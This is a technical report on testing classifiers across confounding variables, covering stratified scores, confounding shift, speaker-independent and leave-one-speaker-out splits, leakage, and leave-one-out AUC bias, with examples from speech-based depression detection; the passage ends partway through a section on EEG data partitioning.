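# Testing classifiers across a confounding variable: held-out speakers, mismatched splits and scores by stratum

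## Confounders, strata and test scores: the terms needed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a voice recording "depressed" or "not depressed". The input is written X and the class, or label, is written Y. Developers build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on training data, which are examples whose class they already know. They then estimate how well it works by scoring it on further examples, called test data. Often both sets come from one collection, split at random. The random split guarantees that training and test data follow the same probability distribution, which Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, call a common assumption of machine learning.

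Under that assumption, a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. Patients tend to move more in a brain scanner than healthy people do, so a program that seems to recognise a disease from brain images may mostly be measuring head motion. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem. Testing a classifier across a confounding variable means dividing the data by that variable (head motion, hospital, speaker, microphone) and checking whether the classifier still scores well.

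### What counts as a confounder

In this report, a confounder, written Z, is a variable that is associated with both the input and the label in the data, and that the classifier is not meant to use to predict the label. The association can be checked by counting, but what the classifier is meant to use depends on the purpose chosen for it. In an example from Chyzhyk and colleagues, age matters for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, but it is a confounder for a researcher who wants to know whether brain images add anything beyond age. Whether a classifier that uses Z is at fault is a separate question, discussed later.

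"Confounder" has an older and stricter meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of an exposure on an outcome. In a study of how exercise affects health, for instance, age is a confounder because it influences both. Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both exposure and outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition fails because controlling for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. They propose instead that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of pre-exposure variables whose control removes the bias. This problem does not arise for a classifier, because nobody is estimating the effect of a voice recording on the speaker's depression, and so Z need not cause anything.

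Usage within machine learning is not settled either. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal sense and using "shortcut" for an unintended feature that a model relies on. In *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019) count a variable as a confounder only if its association with the label differs between the training sample and the population of interest. This report's broader definition is more useful for testing, because a developer seldom knows in advance which population the classifier will be used on.

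### The microphone example

Suppose a research group has 1,200 voice recordings, each of a different person, and wants to build a depression detector. Most of the patients were recorded at a hospital with microphone A, and most of the healthy volunteers at a university laboratory with microphone B. The group randomly sets aside 200 recordings for testing and trains on the other 1,000, 500 from each microphone. Depressed people account for 90% of the training recordings from microphone A and 10% of those from microphone B.

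| Training recordings | Microphone A | Microphone B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not depressed | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Every microphone alters the sound it records, such as by adding a faint hum or weakening high frequencies, so Z is associated with X. The table shows that Z is also associated with Y. Each microphone's column is a stratum, which is the data with one confounder value. Each of the four inner boxes is a cell, which is the data with one label and one confounder value.

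In these data, microphone A is associated with the label "depressed" and microphone B with "not depressed". The 900 recordings whose labels match this association are aligned cases, and the 100 whose labels contradict it are conflicting cases. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", and "bias ratio" for the proportion of conflicting cases, here 10%. If two recordings from the same microphone have different labels, one is aligned and the other is conflicting, and the microphone cannot be used to tell them apart.

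A microphone-only detector outputs "depressed" whenever the recording carries the trace of microphone A, and "not depressed" otherwise. A voice-only detector ignores the microphone and is right 90% of the time in every cell. Because the group chose the 200 test recordings at random, they have about the same proportions as the training data: 90 depressed and 10 healthy people on microphone A, and 10 depressed and 90 healthy people on microphone B. The microphone-only detector gets all 180 aligned cases right and all 20 conflicting cases wrong. The voice-only detector also gets 180 cases right, so both score 90%.

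A larger random test set would not help, because it would only reproduce the proportions more exactly, and neither would averaging over many random splits. In *SpurBreast*, Won et al. (2025) created this situation with breast MRI scans by planting a correlation between a patient's ethnicity and the label. They warn that a model can exploit such a correlation to score highly in training and validation, and then do much worse on test data without it. Counting the correct answers in each cell would immediately separate the two detectors. In the two conflicting cells, the voice-only detector is right on 18 of the 20 recordings and the microphone-only detector on none. But the group can make that count only if somebody wrote down which microphone made each recording, and 20 recordings are weak evidence for a conclusion.

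The example is invented, but it resembles a real case. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) trained classifiers of dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, on parts of recordings that contained no speech. They concluded from the results that classifiers validated on these two widely used databases may be learning the recording environment rather than the disorder.

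### Accuracy, unweighted average recall and AUC

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. Both detectors above got 180 of 200 right, an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. DAIC-WOZ, a standard collection of clinical interviews, has 133 participants without depression and 56 with it, according to *Detecting early signs of depression in the conversational domain* (2022). A program that always answered "not depressed" would be right for 133 of the 189, an accuracy of 70%, but would detect no one with depression.

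Unweighted average recall (UAR) corrects for this. The recall of a class is the share of its members that the classifier identifies, and UAR is the plain average of the recalls, each class counting equally whatever its size:

UAR = (recall of class 1 + … + recall of class K) / K

Always answering "healthy" gives a recall of 100% on the healthy and 0% on the depressed, so the UAR is 50%, which is chance for two classes. Speech researchers have used UAR in their yearly paralinguistics challenges since 2009, according to *The ACM Multimedia 2023 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (2023). Elsewhere it is often called balanced accuracy. UAR corrects only for imbalance between the labels. In the microphone example the labels are already balanced, and the microphone-only detector has a UAR of 90%.

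Many classifiers output a score, and a user then picks the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves. Ties earn half credit, a rule set out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), and the microphone-only detector needs it because it has only two scores to give. The test set holds 100 depressed and 100 healthy people, hence 10,000 pairs:

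- In 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs the depressed person is on microphone A and the healthy one on B, and the detector ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs it is the other way round, and the detector ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 1,800 pairs both people are on the same microphone, and the scores tie.

The AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. In 18% of the pairs, both people used the same microphone, and on those pairs alone the detector's AUC would be 0.5, which is chance. So a high overall AUC can come almost entirely from comparisons between strata.

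The choice of score affects how to interpret results. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five clinical speech collections, once on full recordings and once on the silent parts alone, with no speaker in both training and test data. They reported weighted F1, which combines each class's recall with its precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and averages over classes in proportion to their size. For depression, classifiers scored 0.66 to 0.74 on silence, depending on the acoustic features, and 0.66 to 0.75 on full recordings. But 209 of the 275 people in that collection are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would also score about 0.66. The similar scores are therefore at least as much evidence that the detector is weak as that silence predicts depression. For dysarthria, classifiers generally scored higher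 on silence (0.82 to 0.90) than on full recordings (0.72 to 0.87), but the collection has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set.

Their most puzzling figures come from Neurovoz, a Spanish collection for Parkinson's disease with nearly equal classes. Classifiers given only silence scored 0.65 to 0.71, while a constant answer would score about 0.35, yet the protocol reports the same room conditions and equipment for everyone. Perhaps the conditions differed in some way nobody recorded, or perhaps the silences still contain breathing that the disease affects. Jouaiti and Ma say their study does not identify the source of the cues. It does show that the recording site can be predicted from silence, with a weighted F1 of up to 0.89 in a collection of recordings of people who stutter.

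### Confounding shift and other shifts

The microphone-only detector appears to work while the hospital and the laboratory keep the same practices, but it fails when the link between microphone and diagnosis changes. Landeiro and Culotta call this confounding shift, meaning that P(Y|Z), the probability of each label given the confounder's value, differs between training and test data. In their example, a program infers from people's tweets whether they smoke. In its training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so the program gives positive weight to words that women use more. Among the new users, only 10% of the women smoke, so those words lead to errors.

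Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study the case in which Z is the source of the data, such as one of two hospitals, under the name "provenance shift". They set out why predictions go wrong. Take a feature x that depends on the source and has no direct link to the label, like the hum of a microphone. What it implies about the label passes entirely through the source:

P(Y|x) = sum over z of P(Y|z) × P(z|x)

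If a recording with a hum has a 0.95 probability of coming from microphone A, and 90% of people on A and 10% on B are depressed in the training data, then the probability of depression given a hum is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If the rates are swapped, so that 10% of people on A and 90% on B are depressed, this probability falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The swap changes only P(Y|Z), the probability of depression given the microphone. The hum is still as good a sign of microphone A, half the people are still depressed, and each microphone still makes half the recordings.

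Three other shifts are easy to confuse with this one. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give medical examples of each in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same: a model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Prior shift, also called label shift, is a change in how common the labels are, P(Y), while each class looks the same as before: two hospitals have different rates of a disease whose symptoms do not differ.
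- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the label that goes with a given input. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, the definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, and the same patient could receive a different label.

The categories overlap. Since the hum is part of the input, swapping the microphones changes P(Y|X) and also counts as concept drift. Confounding shift differs in the source of the change, because the way depression sounds on a given microphone can stay the same.

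The names are also used less consistently than the list suggests. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Butler and colleagues use the similar term "confounder shift" for a change in how common the values of a hidden confounder are. If the hospital bought more of microphone A, so that 80% of all recordings came from that model, that would be a confounder shift in their sense. If P(Y|Z) stayed the same, the microphone-only detector would still be right 90% of the time, so its accuracy would not reveal the shift.

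### Nested and crossed designs

Both microphones recorded people with both labels, though in unequal numbers, but a speaker often has only one label. Suppose the group records 100 people ten times each in one month, and Z is the speaker. Each person is either depressed or not throughout, so the table has 100 columns, each with one empty cell. This design is called nested because each speaker has only one label. Clinical trials use the same term, and *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* explains that therapists are nested within treatments if each therapist delivers only one. In a crossed design, each speaker appears with every label. An actor who reads the same sentences in angry, sad and neutral voices provides crossed data for an emotion detector, and a patient recorded both during a depression and after recovery provides crossed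 data for a depression detector.

Nested data contain no conflicting cases, because a speaker's identity fully determines the label. A program that only recognises voices would score 100% on new recordings of the people it was trained on, and *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) presents evidence that current depression detectors rely on speaker identity. Counts by cell cannot reveal such reliance, because the cells needed to detect it are empty. In crossed data, a researcher can compare two recordings of one speaker that have different labels, which the classifier cannot tell apart by speaker identity.

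### Three ways to divide the data

A researcher can fix the problem with a random split by taking Z into account when dividing the data, and there are three main ways to do so. One is to hold out values of Z, so that no value in the test data occurs in the training data. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend this for categorical confounders, such as site or participant. It works well for speakers, and it is the only one of the three methods available when speakers are nested. With only two microphones it works poorly, because the classifier would have to be trained on recordings from just one of them.

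A researcher can also change P(Y|Z) between training and test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the extreme form, in which the correlation between label and confounder in the training data is reversed in the test data. When the pairing of microphones with labels is reversed, the accuracy of the microphone-only detector falls from 90% to 10%, while the voice-only detector stays at 90%.

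The researcher can instead select test cases so that Y and Z are independent, for example by taking equal numbers from all four cells. The microphone-only detector then scores 50%, which is chance, and the voice-only detector still scores 90%. But the group's 1,200 recordings include only about 120 conflicting cases, 60 in each conflicting cell, so a test set with equal cells can hold at most 240 recordings. A test set of that size leaves no conflicting cases for training.

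## How to build speaker-independent and leave-one-speaker-out tests

In the nested example, 100 people, half of them depressed, have ten recordings each. A random split of the 1,000 recordings would leave nearly everyone with recordings in both the training and the test data. A speaker-independent split divides the people, so each person's ten recordings stay together. Because a person's voice is the same in all of their recordings, it is not enough to ensure that the training and test data share no overlapping segments of a recording, as *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* concludes.

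### The procedure step by step

Whether to hold out speakers depends on who will use the classifier. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to split the data by whatever will be new when the system is in use. A diagnostic tool for new patients needs new patients in its test data, whereas a device that adapts to one owner can train on that owner's earlier recordings. The steps below are for a classifier meant for new speakers.

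1. Give each recording a speaker identifier. Segments cut from a recording, and altered copies of it, keep the identifier of the original.
2. Assign whole speakers to a training, a validation and a test group, with similar proportions of depressed people in each. If exact proportions would mean dividing one person's recordings, accept unequal proportions.
3. Using the training speakers alone, estimate everything that depends on data: the averages used for normalisation, the choice of features, the class weights and the model itself.
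4. Use the validation speakers to choose between settings, to decide when to stop training and to set the threshold.
5. Freeze the system and score it once on the test speakers.
6. For cross-validation, discard everything fitted so far and return to step 2 with a new test group, until every speaker has been in a test group once.

In pseudocode:

```
for test_group in make_folds(speakers, balance = label):
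    rest        = speakers - test_group
    val_group   = sample(rest, 20%, balance = label)
    train_group = rest - val_group

    prep = fit_preprocessing(recordings of train_group)
    for setting in settings:
        model[setting] = train(setting, prep, augment(recordings of train_group))
        val_score[setting] = score(model[setting], recordings of val_group)

    best = setting with the highest val_score
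    save predictions of model[best] on recordings of test_group
```

The test is leave-one-speaker-out if `make_folds` returns one speaker at a time, and grouped k-fold if it returns several, where k is the number of folds.

*Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) follows this plan, using five folds of speakers and setting aside about 20% of the training speakers in each fold for validation. It also warns that age and gender may still confound the results. Holding out speakers does not prevent this, because if the patients are older than the healthy volunteers, the held-out patients will be too, and a classifier that detects older voices will still do well.

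By default, five-fold cross-validation of a classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, ignores speakers when it splits the data. The library's guide, *Cross-validation*, recommends GroupKFold for data with several samples per person, and StratifiedGroupKFold if the label proportions should also be similar across folds. Scikit-learn's Pipeline object handles much of step 3 by refitting the preprocessing within each fold.

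### Leave-one-speaker-out or grouped folds

Both methods test every speaker once, and both keep that speaker out of training. They differ in how many models the researcher has to train and how many speakers each model learns from. For the 100 people in the example, before any validation speakers are set aside:

| Method | Models to train | Training speakers per model | Test recordings per model |
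|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-speaker-out | 100 | 99 | 10, from one speaker |
| Grouped ten-fold | 10 | 90 | 100, from ten speakers |
| Grouped five-fold | 5 | 80 | 200, from 20 speakers |

Nested cross-validation, in which the researcher also chooses settings by cross-validation within each training set, requires training many more models. Baygin and colleagues count K × (J × L + 1) models for K outer folds, J inner folds and L candidate settings. With 20 settings and five inner folds, that is 505 models for five outer folds and 10,100 for leave-one-speaker-out with 100 speakers.

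Leave-one-speaker-out trains on almost everyone, so its scores come closer to those of a final model trained on the whole collection. This matters most when there are few speakers. It is unclear whether its estimates are also less reliable. The scikit-learn guide recommends five or ten folds over leaving out single cases, partly because leaving out single cases often gives an error estimate with high variance. Baygin and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated studies, each with 80 independent cases, the equivalent of one recording per speaker. For linear discriminant analysis, a stable method, the standard deviation of the accuracy across studies was 5.5 percentage points with leave-one-out and 6.0 with ten folds. For a decision tree, which can change a great deal when a single case is removed, it was 8.8 and 7.5. A standard deviation estimated from 100 studies is uncertain by about 7%,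 so the difference for the stable method could easily be chance, and even the difference for the tree is modest. The average accuracies were nearly identical. The number of models to train is therefore a better reason than variance to prefer grouped folds.

Researchers tend to choose between leave-one-speaker-out and larger groups of held-out speakers based on how many speakers the collection has. Keesing, Watson and Witbrock, in *Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Spoken Emotion Recognition*, used leave-one-speaker-out on collections with up to 12 speakers and divided the speakers of larger ones into six random groups. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in their audit of emotion classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy*, similarly used leave-one-speaker-out for collections with four and ten speakers, six folds for one with 24 and five folds for one with 107.

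With either method, a researcher can pool all recordings, which gives more weight to people who made more of them, or average the speakers' accuracies, which gives everyone the same weight. If one person made 100 recordings and nine others made ten each, that person's recordings carry more than half of the weight in the pooled accuracy. The speaker average is the better estimate of how the classifier will do for a new person.

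### Conversations between two people

When the recordings are conversations, the held-out unit should be larger than one speaker. IEMOCAP, a much-cited collection of emotional speech, consists of five sessions, each with a different pair of actors. Leave-one-speaker-out would test on one actor and train on the other nine, including the test actor's partner. The partner was recorded in the same conversations, with the same room and script, and often in the same mood, since an argument tends to make both people angry. Leave-one-session-out avoids this overlap by holding out the pair. It requires five models instead of ten, each trained on eight actors instead of nine. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) reports that researchers have not settled on either scheme, so two published scores on IEMOCAP may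 not measure the same thing.

If people change partners, the researcher can draw a line between any two who share a conversation. Everyone connected by these lines, directly or through others, has to go into the same fold. IEMOCAP has five separate pairs, but in some collections everyone is connected, so whole conversations can't be split into speaker-independent folds.

Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-TurnTurk*, describe such a collection, made for predicting when a Turkish speaker is about to yield the turn. Its 11 conversations involve 11 people, and each includes either user_01 (five conversations) or user_03 (six), so the data can form at most two folds with no speaker in common. Even two would require leaving out some conversations, because user_04 and user_06 each talked to both user_01 and user_03. Bayrak and colleagues split the data into five folds by conversation,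 accepted the overlap between speakers, and described their scores as an upper bound for unseen speakers. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only 57, against 50 for always predicting a change of turn.

They propose a leave-one-speaker-out test on the nine other people as future work. This could work because every feature describes only the person who is speaking, so a researcher could test on one person's speech without testing on the partner's. A researcher could also drop user_03's conversations with user_04 and user_06, which would remove 33 of the 254 minutes and leave two groups with no speaker in common: five conversations around user_01 and four around user_03. But a model trained on either group would learn largely from one person's habits.

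### How a speaker-independent test can still leak

A researcher can keep every test speaker out of the training set and still let information about them reach the classifier.

Normalisation is a common way for information about test speakers to leak into an experiment. Researchers usually rescale each acoustic feature by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If they compute these over the whole collection before splitting it, the test speakers influence the scale, although the effect may be small in a large and uniform collection. Rescaling each speaker's features by that speaker's own average can matter much more. Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite an emotion classifier whose published accuracy on RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech, was 75.7% with averages shared by all speakers and 84.3% with separate averages for each speaker, including the test speakers. No test speaker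 was in the training data in either case. The actors in RAVDESS perform nearly all the emotions equally often, so an actor's average is a good baseline for that voice. A system has no such baseline for a speaker it has never recorded. The higher figure would be fair only for a product that collects many recordings of each user before classifying their speech.

In nested data, the same step can remove the difference between classes that the classifier needs to detect. Suppose depressed people speak more quietly than healthy people. Once the researcher subtracts each speaker's average loudness, every speaker has an average of zero, and the groups no longer differ in average loudness.

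Augmentation enlarges the training set with altered copies of recordings, for example with a higher pitch or added background noise. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found that several of the papers they audited augmented the whole collection before splitting it. A random split can then put a recording in the training set and its altered copy in the test set. Splitting by speaker prevents this if the copies keep the speaker's identifier, but the test set still contains artificial recordings that no user would produce. Baah-Mensah and Owusu therefore augmented only the training recordings in their own speaker-independent tests.

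If validation speakers are also in the test group, the researcher chooses settings that suit the test speakers, and the test score comes out too high. If they are also in the training group, the test score is still a fair measure of the model, but the model may be worse. The researcher may choose settings that help it memorise voices, and may keep training it long after it has stopped improving on new speakers. Avoiding both overlaps leaves few training speakers in a small collection, such as two out of four when one is used for testing and one for validation. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, had eight speakers with dysarthria and tried every combination of one test speaker and one validation speaker, which made 8 × 7 = 56 models, each trained on the remaining six people.

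A researcher who runs leave-one-speaker-out for many settings and reports the best result is tuning on the test folds. This is easy to overlook because each model is trained correctly. Suppose a researcher tests 50 systems on the same 200 cases, and each system has a true accuracy of 86%. Baygin and colleagues calculate that the best system will score 91.2% on average if the systems' errors are independent. Systems trained on the same data make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

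Tuning can also favour one method over another. Keesing and colleagues trained four neural networks with fixed settings, but they tuned two settings of a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, by leave-one-speaker-out or leave-one-group-out cross-validation. They describe no inner loop to keep the test speakers out of that choice. The support vector machine scored highest on 7 of the 15 collections. The bias may be slight because they tuned only two settings, but the networks did not have the same advantage.

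A speaker-independent split does not control for sentences that training and test speakers share. The sentence gives no clue to the label if every actor reads every sentence in every emotion. But if patients and healthy volunteers read different texts, the text is a second confounder, and a classifier can recognise it even when the speaker is new. Raja and colleagues were training speech recognisers, which could learn the list of sentences, so they held out sentences as well as speakers, using 385 of the 482 prompts for training and 97 for testing. In a collection where everyone reads everything, holding out a fifth of the speakers and a fifth of the sentences leaves 64% of the recordings for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% combine a training speaker with a test sentence or the reverse, and have to be left out.

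Recording sessions can leak in the same way. If the hospital recorded its patients on one day and the volunteers on another, recordings of new speakers from those two days still carry traces of the day. The remedy is to hold out the whole session or site, not just the speaker. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the official split of FAU-AIBO, a collection of German children's speech from two schools, which uses one school for training and the other for testing. The children, the rooms and anything else peculiar to a school are then all new in the test set. With only two schools, however, the split gives little indication of how much results would vary at a third.

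### Test speakers who have only one label

The AUC is computed from pairs of one positive and one negative recording. A depressed person with ten recordings has ten positive and no negative ones, so there are no pairs, and the AUC for that person alone would be zero divided by zero. Adding more recordings of the same person cannot change this while the label stays the same. UAR is also undefined, because the recall of the missing class has a denominator of zero. Accuracy can still be computed, but for a depressed person it is the share of recordings that the classifier labels "depressed".

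In a nested design, where each speaker belongs to only one class, every leave-one-speaker-out test set contains a single class. *Can We Trust Machine Learning?* (2025) used this method to distinguish autistic from typically developing children, with one child in each test set, and reported precision, recall and F1 averaged over the children. For a typically developing child, recall for autism is zero divided by zero, so such an average depends partly on the value the software substitutes.

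With grouped folds, the researcher can put speakers of both labels in every fold, compute the AUC within each fold and average the results. With leave-one-speaker-out, the researcher must pool the scores of all test speakers and compute a single AUC. Baygin and colleagues favour pooling because readers can check the totals. The scikit-learn guide advises against using pooled predictions to estimate performance, since they come from several different models. There is also a specific reason to avoid pooling when computing the AUC in a nested design.

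### The bias that leave-one-out creates

Suppose 10 depressed and 10 healthy speakers each provide one recording, and the recordings contain no information about depression. A sensible model would ignore its input and output the proportion of depressed speakers in its training data.

- When the test speaker is depressed, the training data hold 9 depressed people out of 19, so the score is 9/19, or about 0.47.
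- When the test speaker is healthy, the training data hold 10 depressed people out of 19, so the score is 10/19, or about 0.53.

Pooling the scores gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, and the depressed person has the lower score in every pair. The AUC is therefore 0, although a model without information should get 0.5. A rule that always predicts the more common label in its training data would also be wrong about all 20 people.

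Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) named and measured this effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. With N cases, the share of positives in the training data is 1/(N − 1) lower when the case left out is positive than when it is negative. A larger collection makes this difference smaller but does not change the ranking, so a model that outputs only the average training label gets an AUC of 0 at any size. A model that outputs the negative of that average gets an AUC of 1 without using the input.

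Real models fall between ignoring the input and relying on it fully. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5, Austin and colleagues found an average of 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests. They attribute the difference to how strongly each model pulls its outputs towards the training average. When a classifier has strong evidence, its AUC falls little, because a small shift can reverse the order only of pairs with nearly equal scores. In four analyses from published medical studies, correcting the bias raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021.

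Their remedy, rebalanced leave-one-out, drops one more case from the training data, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the test case. In the example, a depressed test speaker leaves 9 depressed and 10 healthy people, and dropping a healthy one makes it 9 and 9. A healthy test speaker also leads to 9 and 9. The model without information now gives everybody 0.5, so all the pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5. On 49 public data sets, each cut down to at most 50 cases, the median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

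When speakers have several recordings each, the researcher should drop a whole speaker of the opposite label and weight the recordings so that every speaker counts equally. Otherwise the share of depressed recordings would still vary with the speaker left out. Crossed data don't have this problem if each speaker has the same mix of labels, because removing a speaker leaves the proportions unchanged.

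Grouped folds can also keep the training sets balanced, without dropping anybody. If each of ten folds contains one depressed and one healthy speaker, every training set has 9 of each, and the researcher trains 10 models instead of 20. In *Recent paper*, a discussion of the article on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one commenter says that the bias had been known for a long time and that leaving out two cases was the traditional correction. Balancing the folds removes the bias only if every fold has exactly the same class proportions. When Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time from random data, the average AUC was 0.50 if 20% of the cases were positive, since each fold could have exactly one, but below 0.45 if 10% were. They advise against correcting the bias by rescaling each model's scores by its average score on the training data, because with some models, such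 as nearest-neighbour classifiers, this pushes the AUC of random data above 0.5.

The bias also affects which model settings are chosen. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model simple, and the stronger it is, the closer the outputs stay to the training average. Ordinary leave-one-out therefore makes strongly regularised models look worse than they are. In data on side effects of cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out selected much weaker regularisation than the rebalanced version did. Nested cross-validation does not fix this if the outer loop leaves out one case at a time.

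This bias lowers the score, whereas most of the leaks described earlier raise it. If the depression classifier scores well when speakers overlap and poorly under leave-one-speaker-out, part of the drop may come from the pooling, even if the classifier never used speaker identity. Comparing balanced speaker folds with equally balanced random folds rules out that explanation.

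## What happens to scores when speakers are held out

When researchers train a classifier with and without other recordings of the test speakers, it nearly always scores lower without them. The drop ranges from zero to 63 percentage points. Its size depends heavily on whether each speaker has only one label (nested) or recordings under every label (crossed), and on what else changed between the two training runs.

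### Depression: two training sets and one test set

Yeh and colleagues designed *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (April 2026) so that very little else would change. They used the DAIC-WOZ interviews with 189 people. Each person gave one interview and has one label, so the data are nested. Yeh and colleagues cut the participants' speech into 6,545 segments of five consecutive utterances and divided the people at random into groups of 151 and 38. Half of each person's segments from the smaller group went into a test set of 714 segments. They then built two training sets:

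- The speaker-independent set has all 5,117 segments from the 151 other people.
- The speaker-overlapping set has 4,403 of those segments, chosen at random, and the remaining 714 segments from the 38 test speakers.

Both training sets have 5,117 segments and both models are scored on the same test set, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from the amount of training data or from harder test cases. It can come from either when a researcher simply compares a random split with a split by speaker.

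The classifiers build on wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that other researchers had trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, or on XLS-R, its multilingual successor. Yeh and colleagues either left the network unchanged ("frozen") or trained it further on the depression labels ("fine-tuned"). They also trained an adversarial version of each model, in which a second classifier is trained to name the speaker from the network's internal representation and the network is trained to make that classifier fail. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Naming" is how often the speaker was named correctly in the overlapping condition, where chance is 2.6%, or one in 38.

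| Model | New speakers | Overlapping speakers | Naming | New, adversarial | Overlapping, adversarial | Naming, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, frozen | 54.06 | 76.75 | 95.94 | 57.59 | 75.85 | 93.78 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, fine-tuned | 58.74 | 97.65 | 90.95 | 62.36 | 94.78 | 67.25 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, frozen | 64.47 | 76.26 | 96.22 | 55.90 | 79.55 | 89.36 |
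| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31 | 98.31 | 94.96 | 66.57 | 96.49 | 88.66 |
| XLS-R and acoustic features, frozen | 57.28 | 62.32 | 8.26 | 59.38 | 67.09 | 6.16 |
| XLS-R and acoustic features, fine-tuned | 58.68 | 66.99 | 4.62 | 54.76 | 54.76 | 10.36 |

The fine-tuned model that uses the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 falls from 97.65% to 58.74%, a loss of 39 points. Even 58.74% overstates how well it works, because a model that gives every segment the same answer can probably score 54.76%. The last row has two identical entries of 54.76%, both with an F1 score of 0.7077. A constant answer produces exactly these figures if 391 of the 714 test segments belong to the class it names. Accuracy and precision are then both 391/714 = 54.76% and recall is 100%, so F1 = 2 × 0.5476 / 1.5476 = 0.7077. The model in that row therefore probably gave one answer to everything. The fine-tuned model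 beats that score by 28 segments, about as many as one and a half test speakers contribute. The best speaker-independent result, 70.31%, is further above 54.76%, so more of it could reflect a real signal.

(The F1 column carries the label "macro F1", the average over both classes, but a constant answer would have a macro F1 of only 0.35. With two classes, macro F1 can never exceed accuracy, and several entries do. Accuracy is the safer column to read.)

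Yeh and colleagues use the naming scores to support their explanation that the models recognise voices. Models built on wav2vec 2.0 name the speaker well and score highly on depression when speakers overlap, while those built on XLS-R do neither. But the XLS-R models may simply be worse at everything, which weakens the comparison. The pattern also doesn't hold among the wav2vec models, where the frozen ones name speakers slightly better than the fine-tuned ones but score some 20 points lower on depression. A classifier can use information about identity only if the representation contains it, but finding it there doesn't show that the classifier uses it. In the speaker-independent condition, the naming score is 0.00% for every model, which isn't evidence either way because a classifier cannot name people who were never among its options.

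Adversarial training changed little. For the fine-tuned last-layer model, it cut accuracy at naming speakers from 90.95% to 67.25%, while depression accuracy with overlapping speakers fell only to 94.78%. On new speakers, it helped three of the six models and hurt the other three. Yeh and colleagues conclude that depression and identity are highly entangled in the features these models extract. They may be right, but the method left most of the identity information in place, since the naming score was still 25 times chance. The experiment therefore cannot show how a model would do without that information.

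Yeh and colleagues also divided the people only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different 38 test speakers. The overlapping training set contains more distinct people, up to 189 against 151, and that variety alone could raise the score. A control condition could check this by adding segments from 38 further people who are not in the test. But a quarter more speakers seem unlikely to add 39 points.

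A more serious difficulty is that each person was interviewed only once. The overlapping segments share the test segments' room, microphone position, topic and mood as well as their voice, so the 39 points measure the benefit of training on part of the same interview. In repeated diagnosis, which Yeh and colleagues say this condition simulates, a returning patient would bring a new recording and perhaps a different state of health.

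### One label per person or all of them

If a classifier gains from overlap by memorizing each person's label, the gain should be much smaller when each person has every label. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. They trained more than 100,000 models, using four kinds of neural network on three tasks. The two nested tasks were distinguishing Parkinson's patients from healthy people, and distinguishing among people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people. The third task was crossed, because each of 106 people performed all four actions to be classified: opening and closing the left fist, opening and closing the right fist, and imagining each of these.

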